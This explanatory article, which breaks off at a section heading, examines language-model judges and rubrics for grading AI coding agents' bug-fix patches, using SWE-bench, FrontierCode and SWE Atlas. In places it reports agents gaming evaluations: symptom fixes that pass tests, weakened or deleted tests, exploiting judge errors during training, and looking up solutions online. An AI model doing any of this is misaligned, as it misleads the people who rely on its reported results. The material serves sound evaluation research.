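# Language models as judges of bug fixes written by AI coding agents

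## Deciding whether a patch fixes a bug

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. It takes a bug report and a copy of the software and returns a patch, a set of code changes usually written as a diff (the lines to remove and the lines to add). Someone then has to decide whether the patch fixes the bug. In automated program repair, a research field that long predates these agents, people decided by running tests or having a developer read the code. Researchers and companies now also use a second language model, called a judge, which is prompted to assess the patch and return a verdict or a score.

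Using a language model as a judge costs less than paying a developer to review the patch. The model can work without a test environment, and it may detect faults that no test covers. It can also accept bad patches and reject good ones, so its usefulness depends on how often it makes each error.

### One bug, from report to verdict

A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) illustrates this with a patch for a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that, with automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. The report became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects.

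For such a task, an agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that will be used to grade its work. *ChainSWE* (2026) prints a typical set of instructions: write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source code, rerun the script to confirm that the error is gone, and leave the test files alone. The agent also searches for the relevant files and reads them. Its trajectory is the full record of this work, including its messages, commands and edits and the outputs it saw. *SWE-rebench* (2025) prints an example by GPT-4.1. An execution trace, by contrast, is the record of a program's run, such as test logs, stack traces, or coverage data on which lines of code ran.

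The SymPy crash came from a safety check that computes the imaginary part of each coordinate, `im(a)`, and raises an error if Python treats the result as true. With evaluation off, `im` always returns something that Python treats as true, so the check rejects every point. CodeStory, the agent in this example, put the check under a new condition, `if evaluate:`, so it no longer runs when evaluation is off. SymPy's developers instead changed the check to raise the error only if `im(a).is_zero is False`. Their accepted fix is the reference patch, which many papers call the gold or oracle patch.

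SWE-bench uses two groups of tests to determine whether a patch succeeds. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is applied. For this bug, a test that builds an ordinary point with evaluation off would be enough. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, which helps detect patches that break working behavior. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django patch that was meant to make a database filter handle named tuples. The agent's patch unpacked values of every type, not just named tuples, which broke ordinary lists and tuples and caused five pass-to-pass tests to fail.

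CodeStory's SymPy patch passes every test that SWE-bench runs. But when evaluation is off, the patched library creates a point with a truly imaginary coordinate, while the reference patch raises an error. Wang and colleagues found the difference using a test that a language model had generated to tell the two patches apart. The mistake seems easy to make, since *Agent KB* (2025), a system that stores advice for later agents, includes a note on what looks like the same bug, with advice not to skip the check for truly imaginary inputs.

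*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) includes a complete prompt for judging whether a patch resolves an issue. The prompt casts the model as an expert software engineer reviewing an agent's change to an open-source Python repository, and supplies the repository's name, the issue and the patch. To count as resolving the issue, the patch must fix the problem as the maintainers would expect, pass the repository's tests for the issue, and leave existing functionality working. The model must reply with a rationale of two to five sentences, the word RESOLVED or NOT_RESOLVED, and a probability between 0 and 1 that the patch resolves the issue.

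A good reply on the SymPy patch would be NOT_RESOLVED, with the rationale that the change switches the check off instead of correcting it. The diff contains only part of the evidence for this, the check being moved under a condition. Wang and colleagues also had to read the definitions of `im` and `is_zero` elsewhere in the repository before they understood the bug. Li's judge is patch-only, meaning it has the bug report and the patch but no repository, trajectory or test result, so it would have to know those definitions from training or guess at them.

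### Test-passing patches and valid patches

A test-passing patch makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others that are run. A valid patch removes the underlying bug, and a competent reviewer would accept it as a fix. Program-repair researchers have long distinguished the two, usually calling them "plausible" and "correct". Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, use pass@k to measure success on the tests and valid@k to measure success by the standard of human review, where k is the number of attempts the agent gets.

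CodeStory's patch passes the tests but is invalid. It is also a symptom fix, which hides the visible failure without removing its cause. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of kernel crashes, describes similar patches that stop the crash triggered by its test program but mishandle other states or the related error handling.

A patch can be valid without resembling the reference patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' code, some by changing a different part of the program. Comparing a patch line by line with the reference is therefore not enough to determine whether it is valid.

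Tests cannot settle whether a patch fixes a bug, partly because they cover too little. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass. Coverage figures give only limited assurance because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a test can execute a changed line without checking the behavior that the change affected.

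Tests can also require more than the issue describes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. The first is a pylint issue about adding Python's type hints to generated diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a different function name fails with an import error. The second is a SymPy issue about a missing root in a function for modular equations. The developers had fixed three separate issues in a single change, and the tests check all three, so a patch that fixes only the described issue fails. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, lists both overly strict tests and tests with low coverage among the faults of SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified.

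Writing more tests improves coverage, but determining the expected results is a harder problem. If they come from running the reference patch, a new test may catch a real fault or penalize a legitimate difference. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish differences in behavior from errors. A difference can be observed, but to call it an error, a judge has to decide what the software was supposed to do.

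### The forms a judge takes

The simplest output is yes or no, as in Li's prompt, perhaps with a stated confidence. Some judges answer several narrower questions instead. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, asks its judge whether the patch repairs the changes that caused the damage, and separately whether the repair is principled or just bypasses the faulty logic. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives one hidden test at a time and predicts, without running anything, whether the patch would pass it. The overall verdict is favorable only if the judge predicts a pass on every test.

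A numerical score allows partial credit. Guan and colleagues' SWE-Judge gives up to two points for how the code reads and up to two for how it runs. One agent's patch for a spreadsheet library fixed the reported error but missed related cases across worksheets. SWE-Judge gave it a quarter of the marks, while a pass-or-fail script gave it zero. Someone still has to choose a cutoff to act on a score. A higher cutoff accepts fewer bad patches but also rejects more good ones.

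A judge can also compare patches, for instance by choosing the better of two. This may be easier than deciding whether a single patch fixes the bug, but the better patch may still not fix it, since both may treat only a symptom. Language-model judges are also known to favor answers in a particular position, so the order of the two patches can affect the result.

Judges differ in their input as well as their output. A reference-aware judge gets the developers' patch or tests, while a reference-free judge has to work out the intended behavior from the issue and the code. A judge with a reference can still accept a different solution. Guan and colleagues ran SWE-Judge both ways on an agent's implementation of a new Django template filter. With the reference patch, it called the agent's code "functionally identical" and gave it full marks. Without the reference, it gave the patch one point out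 of four, marking it down for leftover merge conflicts in a test file. In ordinary maintenance, nobody has a reference patch for a bug that is still open.

Many judges also use a rubric, a written list of criteria for assessing the patch. One criterion might be that the change fixes the faulty code rather than working around it in the test. A blocker is a criterion that the patch must meet to be accepted, whatever its other scores. Shi and colleagues have a model draft a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the reference patch. Developers then correct the draft. The judge thus benefits from the reference patch through the rubric.

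The largest practical difference between judges is whether they answer a single prompt or act as agents. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes an agent judge as a model that can use tools and examine the intermediate steps of the work under review as well as its result. SWE-Judge, which is an agent, first extracts the root cause, the expected behavior and the important edge cases from the issue and the reference patch. Then it checks the submitted code against that list, runs the tests and reads the raw logs. It can also write its own tests. In one case, the software was supposed to delete a user's profile images from disk, but the coding agent's own tests didn't cover deleting the whole account. SWE-Judge wrote a test that created dummy images and deleted the account, and found that three files remained. A single-prompt judge might have suspected this from the code but could not have checked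 it. Agent judges need more computation per patch and an environment in which the software runs.

### What judges are for

Judges are most visibly used in benchmarking, where they can grade patches that lack adequate tests or supplement the tests with a second opinion. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, for example, checks whether the crash stops and also has a judge assess the patch. Agent developers also use judges to compare a new version of an agent with the old one before release, which is the use that concerns Li.

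A judge can also choose which patch to submit when one agent attempts the same bug several times or several agents attempt it once each. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three different models each propose a patch for every issue and Gemini 2.5 Flash selects one. For this use, the judge only needs to rank a valid patch above the invalid ones for the same bug, so scoring every patch too high does no harm if the order is right.

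Developers can use a judge's verdicts as the reward when training an agent, adjusting the model to make the kinds of patches the judge accepts more likely. This use requires an especially reliable judge, because the agent can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Li notes the earlier finding that, under prolonged optimization against a fixed reward model, the measured reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Judges can also help clean the training data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), models from two families labeled test-passing patches without access to the reference patch or the tests. Counterexamples that confirmed a patch was wrong then became new tests.

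Companies can also use a judge to filter patches before human review, so that developers read only the ones it accepts. A false acceptance then wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A false rejection can do more harm, because a working fix is lost and nobody finds out. Wu and colleagues report that several earlier automatic filters reduced reviewers' workload but also discarded correct fixes. If accepted patches are merged without human review, a false acceptance is the more harmful error.

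### Measuring a judge's errors

How much each kind of error matters depends heavily on how the judge is used, so a single accuracy figure describes a judge poorly. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad patches that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good patches that it rejects. Papers often call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate, and often report one minus the false rejection rate, which is called the true positive rate or recall.

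Both rates are measured against labels that mark each patch as good or bad, so they depend on where the labels come from. A NOT_RESOLVED verdict on CodeStory's patch is correct under labels from careful reviewers but counts as a false rejection under labels from SWE-bench's tests. Li therefore treats test results as a reference standard and not as the truth.

Suppose 100 patches have reliable labels, and 60 of them are valid. The judge accepts 54 of the valid patches and 16 of the 40 invalid ones. The last column of the table shows the results for the same judge, with the same two error rates, on a stronger agent that writes 90 valid patches in 100.

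| Measure | Calculation | 60 of 100 valid | 90 of 100 valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid patches accepted | count | 54 of 60 | 81 of 90 |
| Invalid patches accepted | count | 16 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| False acceptance rate | invalid accepted ÷ all invalid | 40% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | valid rejected ÷ all valid | 10% | 10% |
| Youden index | acceptance rate for valid − acceptance rate for invalid | 0.50 | 0.50 |
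| Precision | valid accepted ÷ all accepted | 77% | 95% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 78% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The Youden index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad patches at the same rate, such as one that accepts every patch.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement between two raters, here the judge and the labels, exceeds the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the first case, the judge agrees with the labels on 78 of the 100 patches, the 54 valid ones it accepts and the 24 invalid ones it rejects. The judge accepts 70% of all patches, and 60% are valid, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 54%. Kappa divides the judge's margin over chance by the largest possible margin, which gives (0.78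 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52.

Precision is the share of accepted patches that are valid, which is what a team needs to know before merging them. But it depends on the agent as well as the judge. In the table, precision rises from 77% with the weaker agent to 95% with the stronger one, although the judge is the same. Accepting every patch from the stronger agent would already give a precision of 90%. Precision figures from agents of different ability are therefore not comparable. Kappa has a similar weakness, falling from 0.52 to 0.41 with the same judge. The two error rates and the Youden index stay the same only because the example holds them fixed. Whether a real judge's error rates stay the same from one agent to the next has to be tested by experiment.

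The judge's rejections are also wrong more often with the stronger agent. Of the patches it rejects, 6 of 30 are valid fixes when the weaker agent writes them, but most are (9 of 15) when the stronger agent does.

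## What a rubric for bug fixes contains and how it is scored

A rubric breaks the question of whether a patch fixes a bug into narrower ones that a judge can answer one at a time. Whoever writes the rubric decides beforehand what a fix has to do, so the verdict depends on those choices as well as on the judge's reading of the code. Even a careful judge can reject a good patch because a criterion was badly chosen, or accept a bad one because a criterion is missing.

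*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 developers wrote its rubrics, each for open-source projects they maintain. For *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), professional engineers wrote rubrics for answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behavior). SWE Atlas has no bug-fixing tasks, but its rubrics cover several concerns that also apply to bug fixes. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored the repository and wrote the rubric itself.

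### Whether the patch repairs the bug

To apply a root-cause criterion, a judge has to find where the bad value or state first arises and compare that location with the code the patch changes. The two may be in different files, so the judge needs the surrounding code. A stack trace also helps, because it lists the calls that led to the failure. Raghavendra and colleagues give an example from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, in which saving a figure with an inset plot crashed. Matplotlib was passing `None` where later code expected a renderer, the component that draws the figure. An agent's patch returned a zero-size dummy box whenever the renderer was missing. The patch passed all the benchmark's tests but scored low on the rubric.

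Judges can also apply this criterion too severely. They may reject a check for a missing value as a symptom fix even when the function's contract lets callers omit that value, which makes the check the right repair. This mistake is less likely if the criterion states the specific cause ("the importer never sets the currency") than if it only refers to "the root cause".

Another criterion requires the patch to fix every instance of the bug. Programmers copy code and write parallel versions of it, so a mistake in one function is often present in similar functions. The judge has to search the repository for these other copies, because unfixed copies don't appear in the diff and a judge that sees only the patch can accept an incomplete fix. A judge can also demand an unnecessary change to code that only looks similar. If the bug is a missing value, for example, the other code may already get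 that value from somewhere else.

Using an API correctly means following each function's signature, which defines the arguments it takes, and its contract, which defines what it does with them and what it returns. Both can change between versions of a library. One SWE Atlas task, in the load-testing tool k6, required a new method that returns a stored result when called again with the same input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a method with the right name, but it ran the module again on every call. A hidden test that called the method twice failed on all three attempts. A judge that checked only the method's name and arguments would have missed the error.

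For this criterion, the judge needs the definitions of the functions that the patch calls, taken from the installed version of the library. Without them, it relies on what it learned in training, which may describe an older release. It may then report that a recently added function doesn't exist, or accept a call to one that has since been removed. An import test or a type checker can settle many of these cases quickly, so it makes sense to run one before asking a language model.

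### Side effects and tests

Regression risk is the chance that a patch breaks something that used to work. For SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues checked for this with the project's own tests, much as SWE-bench does with its pass-to-pass tests. A judge can look for damage that the tests don't cover, but it needs the code that calls the changed functions and a specific criterion. If the criterion is whether the patch might break something, a model can nearly always think of a caller that would break, whether or not one exists. "Lists and tuples still work as filter values" would have been a better criterion for the Django patch described earlier, which unpacked values of every type.

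Scope criteria penalize changes that the fix doesn't need, such as edits to unrelated files or a new layer of classes around a one-line repair. A program can count the files and lines changed, but deciding whether a new helper function was necessary requires knowledge of the project, which may already have one that does the same job. Scope criteria can also conflict with the requirement to fix every instance of a bug. If the size limit is based on a reference patch that repaired only one instance, an agent that repairs all of them may exceed it.

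When an agent adds tests, the rubric may also cover their quality. A useful test fails when the bug is present and checks the behavior that the bug affected. Reading a test is a poor way to find out whether it does this. In a SWE Atlas task on paperless-ngx, a document manager, GPT-5.4 had to write tests for a function that processes mail. Raghavendra and colleagues then replaced the body of that function with `return 0` to see whether the tests would fail. The tests still passed, because the agent had chosen a case with nothing to process, in which the correct result was also 0. The reference tests failed because they covered messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move.

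This kind of check catches only some weak tests. Raghavendra and colleagues call theirs a coarse signal because it removes the function's whole body, while a real bug may affect only one branch. Such checks also can't show whether a test failed for the right reason. A test that imports a function introduced by the patch will fail on the old code with an import error, regardless of what it checks.

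A criterion against weakening existing tests covers deleted assertions, skipped tests, looser tolerances and expected values changed to match the patch's output. To apply it, the judge needs the diff of the test files as well as the source code. For refactoring tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues automate this check by failing any patch that modifies a test file. The rule suits refactoring because behavior should stay the same. In bug fixing, an existing test may assert the faulty result, and a correct patch then has to change that test. A workable criterion allows that edit but requires unrelated assertions to stay as strict as before.

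Some criteria concern how the agent worked, so the judge can assess them only from the trajectory. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses 28 yes-or-no items, including whether the agent misunderstood the goal, ignored explicit instructions or skipped relevant code and documentation. The judge flags an item only if it finds specific evidence in the trajectory, so missing evidence counts in the agent's favor. That is reasonable for items about bad conduct. It would be risky for a criterion such as whether the agent fixed every instance of a bug, because the evidence of failure is in code the agent never opened.

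### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch. The first version, released in June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Lu and colleagues grade its patch on six axes:

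- behavioral correctness, or whether the patch solves the problem
- regression safety, or whether existing code still works
- mechanical cleanliness, or whether the patch passes the project's build, lint and style checks
- test correctness, or whether the agent's own tests capture the desired behavior
- scope, or whether the patch touches only what it needs to
- code quality, which covers readability, sound design and the project's conventions

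The graders use ordinary programs where they can and a language model for the rest.

| Axis | Check | What decides | Passes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | Run hidden tests on the patched code | Code | All tests pass |
| Behavioral correctness, complex tasks | Adapt the tests or the application code to the patch, then run the tests | Model, then code | The adapted tests pass |
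| Regression safety and mechanical cleanliness | Run a shell command | Code | The command reports success |
| Test correctness | Run the agent's tests on the original, broken code | Code | The tests fail |
| Scope | Check which files changed, how much changed and, for some tasks, where in a file | Code, with a model for the location or nature of a change | The patch stays within the limits |
| Code quality | Review the diff against a written instruction | Model | The model's score reaches a threshold |

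The model has a larger role than the table suggests. A member of the FrontierCode team, swyx, estimated on Hacker News that the rubrics contain 3,000 items in total, an average of 20 per task, and that a language model grades about 60% of the items.

Each item is either a blocker or a non-blocker. The maintainers' blockers include correctness and may include performance or scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style, type safety and readability, where a flaw would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all rubric items it satisfies. The benchmark reports both the pass rate and the average score. The average score can't exceed the pass rate, because only passing patches earn marks and each earns at most 100%. For example, a model that averages 45% may have passed half the tasks with a score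 of about 90% on each.

A patch can behave correctly and still fail a blocker. One task in a C++ project required adding a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and using it for every warning in the code. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the standard error stream. This prints the same output as sending every line through the function, but if a maintainer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the two parts of the message will end up in different places. The rubric treats this as a blocker, so the patch scores zero. That is a defensible standard for good code, but someone who only wanted to know whether the warnings now print correctly would consider the score a false rejection.

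The hidden tests have to accept solutions that differ from the reference. Lu and colleagues use a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, to match the names and wording in the agent's patch. The edited tests then run normally. This could allow patches like the earlier one for pylint, which failed because of a function name, to pass. But the model could also hide a real failure, for example by treating the wrong type of error as a harmless difference in wording. Lu and colleagues give no error rate for this step.

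#### Testing the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to break the rubric in what Cognition calls a "hack report." The author plays a lazy or adversarial programmer, writes a deliberately incorrect or incomplete solution, and tries to get it to pass. If it passes, the rubric needs another criterion or a stricter one. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and the rubric is too rigid if that solution fails. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for more ways to cheat the rubric.

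The author then writes four more solutions meant to score at different points between 0% and 100%. These test whether the rubric separates mediocre patches from good ones, which matters for the score even when both pass. An experienced contributor reviews the task, often several times, and then a Cognition researcher does. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

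Lu and colleagues credit this process with an 81% reduction in errors, but they describe the figure in two ways. In their post's summary, FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later in the post, it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks," where misclassifications include both false positives and false negatives. These claims differ because stricter criteria can reduce a benchmark's false positives while making it reject more good patches. Lu and colleagues attribute the figure to an analysis of agent trajectories but don't say who decided which grades were wrong.

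The first post doesn't report how often the model grader agrees with the maintainers, and neither does its successor's account of grading and quality control. The maintainers wrote and checked the criteria, which is good evidence that the rubrics reflect their standards, but the model may still apply a criterion such as "follows the project's conventions" differently than they would. The rate of agreement is the most important missing measurement because a model grades more than half the items.

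#### Version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, keeps the same method but draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness conditions that the task description doesn't state but that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code. One such condition is that the agent fixes every instance of a bug. In Cognition's example, the prompt identifies a bug in one code path, and a sibling path has the same bug.

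Criteria like these address agents' common failing of doing only what the issue describes, but they depend heavily on what the rubric's author thinks an agent should infer. A thoroughness criterion may require work that the issue doesn't mention, but that work should follow from the issue and the code. The tests for the SymPy task with three fixes also required more than the issue mentioned, but nothing in the issue pointed to the other two problems. An author who knows the repository well may find it hard to tell these cases apart.

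More blockers can also mean more false rejections. Suppose a grader has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a good patch on each blocker, and these errors are independent. It would reject about 18% of good patches with 10 blockers and about 25% with 14. Rubric writers can offset this by making each blocker easier to grade, and Cognition reports that the new criteria are more specific.

Scores fell on FrontierCode 2.0, some much more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% on version 1.1, an intermediate revision, to 45.5%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The thoroughness criteria may explain part of the decline, but the tasks also changed. On average, the reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

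Cognition also audited the reference solutions and found subtle edge cases in code the projects had already merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project accepted, up from 60% in the first version. An auditing agent also discovered a security vulnerability in one project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A rubric drafted from the accepted fix alone could have included such mistakes in its criteria.

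The scoring rules now also cover how the agent behaves. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the earlier revision, notes that Cognition gives a zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up a source that contains the solution. The zero makes sense in a benchmark, which measures what the agent can do by itself. But the patch may still be valid, so a company deciding whether to merge it would have less reason to reject it.

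### Mandatory and optional criteria in SWE Atlas

SWE Atlas also separates mandatory criteria from optional ones, but results on the optional ones only describe the work and don't affect the final score. A refactoring patch has to pass the regression tests and satisfy every mandatory criterion. The mandatory criteria cover whether the patch achieved the restructuring, removed the old code and avoided harmful changes such as breaking an interface. Updating comments and documentation is optional. For test writing, the agent must cover all the required behavior, while test placement and adherence to local conventions are optional.

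This makes the final result easier to interpret than FrontierCode's average, because every passing patch has met the same conditions. But two passing patches get the same result even if one is much tidier. FrontierCode's non-blockers can distinguish between them, though someone has to decide how much each kind of tidiness should count.

Rubric items made a large difference to the refactoring results. With tests alone, each model in Raghavendra and colleagues' study would have passed 60% to 80% of the time. The share of patches that met every mandatory rubric item was roughly 15 to 40 points lower. The regression tests can show whether the program still behaves as before, but not whether the agent finished reorganizing it.

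The refactoring judge gets the task description, the diff and one criterion, and answers YES or NO with a justification. It is instructed not to consider whether the criterion is good. If a criterion contains several requirements, the patch must meet all of them. If it lists examples after a phrase such as "for example," the patch needs to satisfy only one. These instructions leave most of the judgment to the engineers who wrote the rubric. A precise criterion can make up for the judge's lack of access to the repository. For instance, if the criterion names the old method that the patch should remove, the judge can look for its removal in the diff.

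Negative criteria, which describe something the patch should avoid, are easy to word badly. One example in the judge's prompt reads "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code." The judge is supposed to answer YES if the patch does introduce such code, and a separate program converts that answer into a fail. But the statement is literally true of a patch that adds no unsafe code, so the judge could naturally answer YES for a good patch too. Wording the criterion as "Introduces unsafe code" would avoid the problem.

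Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models with human graders on 200 gradings of individual rubric items. Cohen's kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose as the judge. Agreement was high, but the graded work came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so both were partly grading their own output. The figures also cover only single items. A patch has to satisfy every mandatory item, so one wrong NO on a mandatory item is enough to reject it.

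### A worked score

The rules for combining a rubric's items can matter as much as the items. In an invented example, an accounting program imports invoices from spreadsheet files and from a bank's data feed, and neither import path sets the invoice's currency field. When a user opens a report containing one of these invoices, the program raises an exception. The bug report mentions only invoices from spreadsheets.

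The rubric has six criteria, each with a weight of 2 or 3. The score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by 16, the total weight of all six. Raghavendra and colleagues use the same formula for their agent-written rubrics, with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). When they compare rubric scores with test results, they use 0.7 as the acceptance threshold.

Three agents submit patches. The first catches the exception in the report and prints the amount without a currency. The second sets the currency for spreadsheet imports but not for the bank feed. The third sets it correctly for both but also rewrites the import system around a new set of classes.

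| Criterion | Weight | Swallows the exception | Repairs one path | Sprawling rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Every instance | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| API use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No regression | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scope | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests intact | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Score | | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Verdict at 0.7 | | Reject | Accept | Accept |
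| Verdict at 0.7, "every instance" a blocker | | Reject | Reject | Accept |

With a pass mark of 0.7, the half-fix passes, although the program will still fail on every invoice from the bank. If "every instance" is a blocker, the half-fix is rejected and the rewrite's result doesn't change. The other important criteria have the same weakness. A patch that fixes the bug on both paths but deletes an inconvenient test also scores 13 out of 16, and it passes unless "tests intact" is a blocker too.

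The patch that swallows the exception gets 10 of the 16 points. An empty patch would get the same score, because it misuses no API, breaks nothing, stays in scope and leaves the tests alone. Patches that do no harm therefore all score from 10 to 16, and a score of 0.63, which looks like partial success, may mean that the agent achieved nothing.

Raising the pass mark to 0.85 would reject the half-fix and still accept the rewrite. In this rubric, any patch that fails a 3-point criterion would fall below that mark, so all four such criteria would act as blockers. But adding items to the rubric can undo this. If it gained ten style items worth 1 point each, and every patch satisfied them, the half-fix would score 23 out of 26, or 0.88, and pass again. Even the patch that swallows the exception would score 20 out of 26, or 0.77, which is enough to pass at the original mark of 0.7. Actual blockers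 don't have this problem, because their effect doesn't depend on the number of other items.

A blocker works only if the judge can apply it. When a judge reviews the half-fix from the patch alone, it has a sensible change to the spreadsheet importer and no information about the bank feed. If it treats the importer as the only faulty path, it marks "every instance" as satisfied and gives the patch full marks. Rewriting the criterion as "invoices from both spreadsheets and the bank feed have a currency" would specify both sources the judge needs to check.

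### Binary items, grades and overall verdicts

Binary items are easy to combine and audit, and models tend to answer them consistently if each covers a single point. When Raghavendra and colleagues had Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers to codebase questions five times, it gave the same result every time on 99.2% of 510 items. Their study of agent-written rubrics found that grading was more consistent when a stronger model had worded the items. GPT-5's answers varied across five trials on 2% of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. A reliable judge needs to be consistent, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate because it can repeat the same mistake in every trial.

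Grades can record a patch's partial progress, which is useful for ranking or for training an agent, but they also make it easier for an incomplete repair to pass. If the invented rubric gave half credit for fixing one of the two import paths, the half-fix would rise from 13 points to 14.5, a score of 0.91, and rank above the sprawling rewrite that fixes both. FrontierCode has the model score code quality, then applies a threshold to turn that score into a pass or a fail.

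A judge may also be unable to justify either YES or NO because it can't see the code that would settle the question. If it has to choose anyway, treating missing evidence as a pass accepts more bad patches, and treating it as a failure rejects more good ones. A third answer, "cannot tell," could send the patch to a person or to a judge with access to the repository.

Some judges return one overall verdict instead of scoring a patch. Li's judge does this, and so does Google's, described by Shi and colleagues, although Google's applies a bug-specific rubric. Such a judge can weigh a small fault in context, or reject a patch for a reason not listed in any rubric. But it may also accept a patch that fails a requirement because the code looks good overall, and a short explanation may not reveal this.

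Separate items make it easier to see why a patch was rejected, and they help the judge choose among several patches for the same bug. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics*, point out that a long rubric can separate a patch that meets 18 of 22 items from one that meets 15, while the two might score the same on a five-item rubric. The advantage depends on what the extra items measure. If the patch that scores 15 fixes the bug and the one that scores 18 is only tidier, the longer rubric makes the judge's choice worse.

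A fixed list of items also misses any fault that its authors didn't anticipate. Suppose an agent sets the currency to US dollars for every imported invoice. Both paths now fill in the field, the exception is gone, and the patch is small. A judge could reasonably award all 16 points, although the program will label euro invoices as dollars. A hack report like Cognition's is designed to identify such a patch before an agent writes one. The remedy is an item requiring the currency to match the imported data.

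### Over-specified criteria

An over-specified criterion requires a detail that a correct fix doesn't need, often one taken from the reference patch. If the developers corrected the invented bug by adding a line to each importer, a rubric based on their patch might require both importers to set the currency. An agent could instead fix the bug in a shared function that both importers call. Its patch would be valid, and perhaps better, but would fail the criterion as written. Both solutions would meet the criterion "Every imported invoice has the currency given in its source".

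Vague criteria also cause problems. For a Django issue, Raghavendra and colleagues contrast a criterion that the patch should touch "the right code path" with one that names the file to modify, the interface to preserve and the edge case to handle. The detailed version is much easier to grade because the judge doesn't have to work out which path is right, but it fails any valid fix made in a different file. The interface and the edge case belong in the rubric because they describe what the software should do. It is better to give the file name as a likely location than to require changes there.

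Scoring the developers' own fixes gives a rough measure of over-specification. Raghavendra and colleagues scored developers' patches that the projects had accepted and that passed all the benchmark's tests. The patches averaged 0.82 with rubrics by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.67 with rubrics by Qwen3-32B. They lost marks most consistently on the items about which files to change and how much, where the rubrics could be more exact than the fix required. Some of the deductions may reflect real flaws, since accepted fixes have them too. But the 0.67 average is below the 0.7 threshold, so a typical accepted fix would be at risk of rejection with the weaker model's rubrics.

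Human review can remove many of these criteria. For SWE Atlas, three experts independently audited each task, and Raghavendra and colleagues dropped any rubric item that at least two of them marked as invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive. FrontierCode checks more directly for criteria that reject valid patches, by testing whether deliberately unusual but valid solutions fail. This check covers only the solutions someone thought to try, and agents will keep producing valid patches that nobody anticipated.

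## Studies that compare judges with human reviewers

If two developers review a patch and disagree, a judge that answers yes or no has to disagree with one of them. Disagreement between reviewers therefore limits how well any judge can agree with them, and reviewers often agree only modestly on whether a bug fix is valid.

### How far reviewers agree

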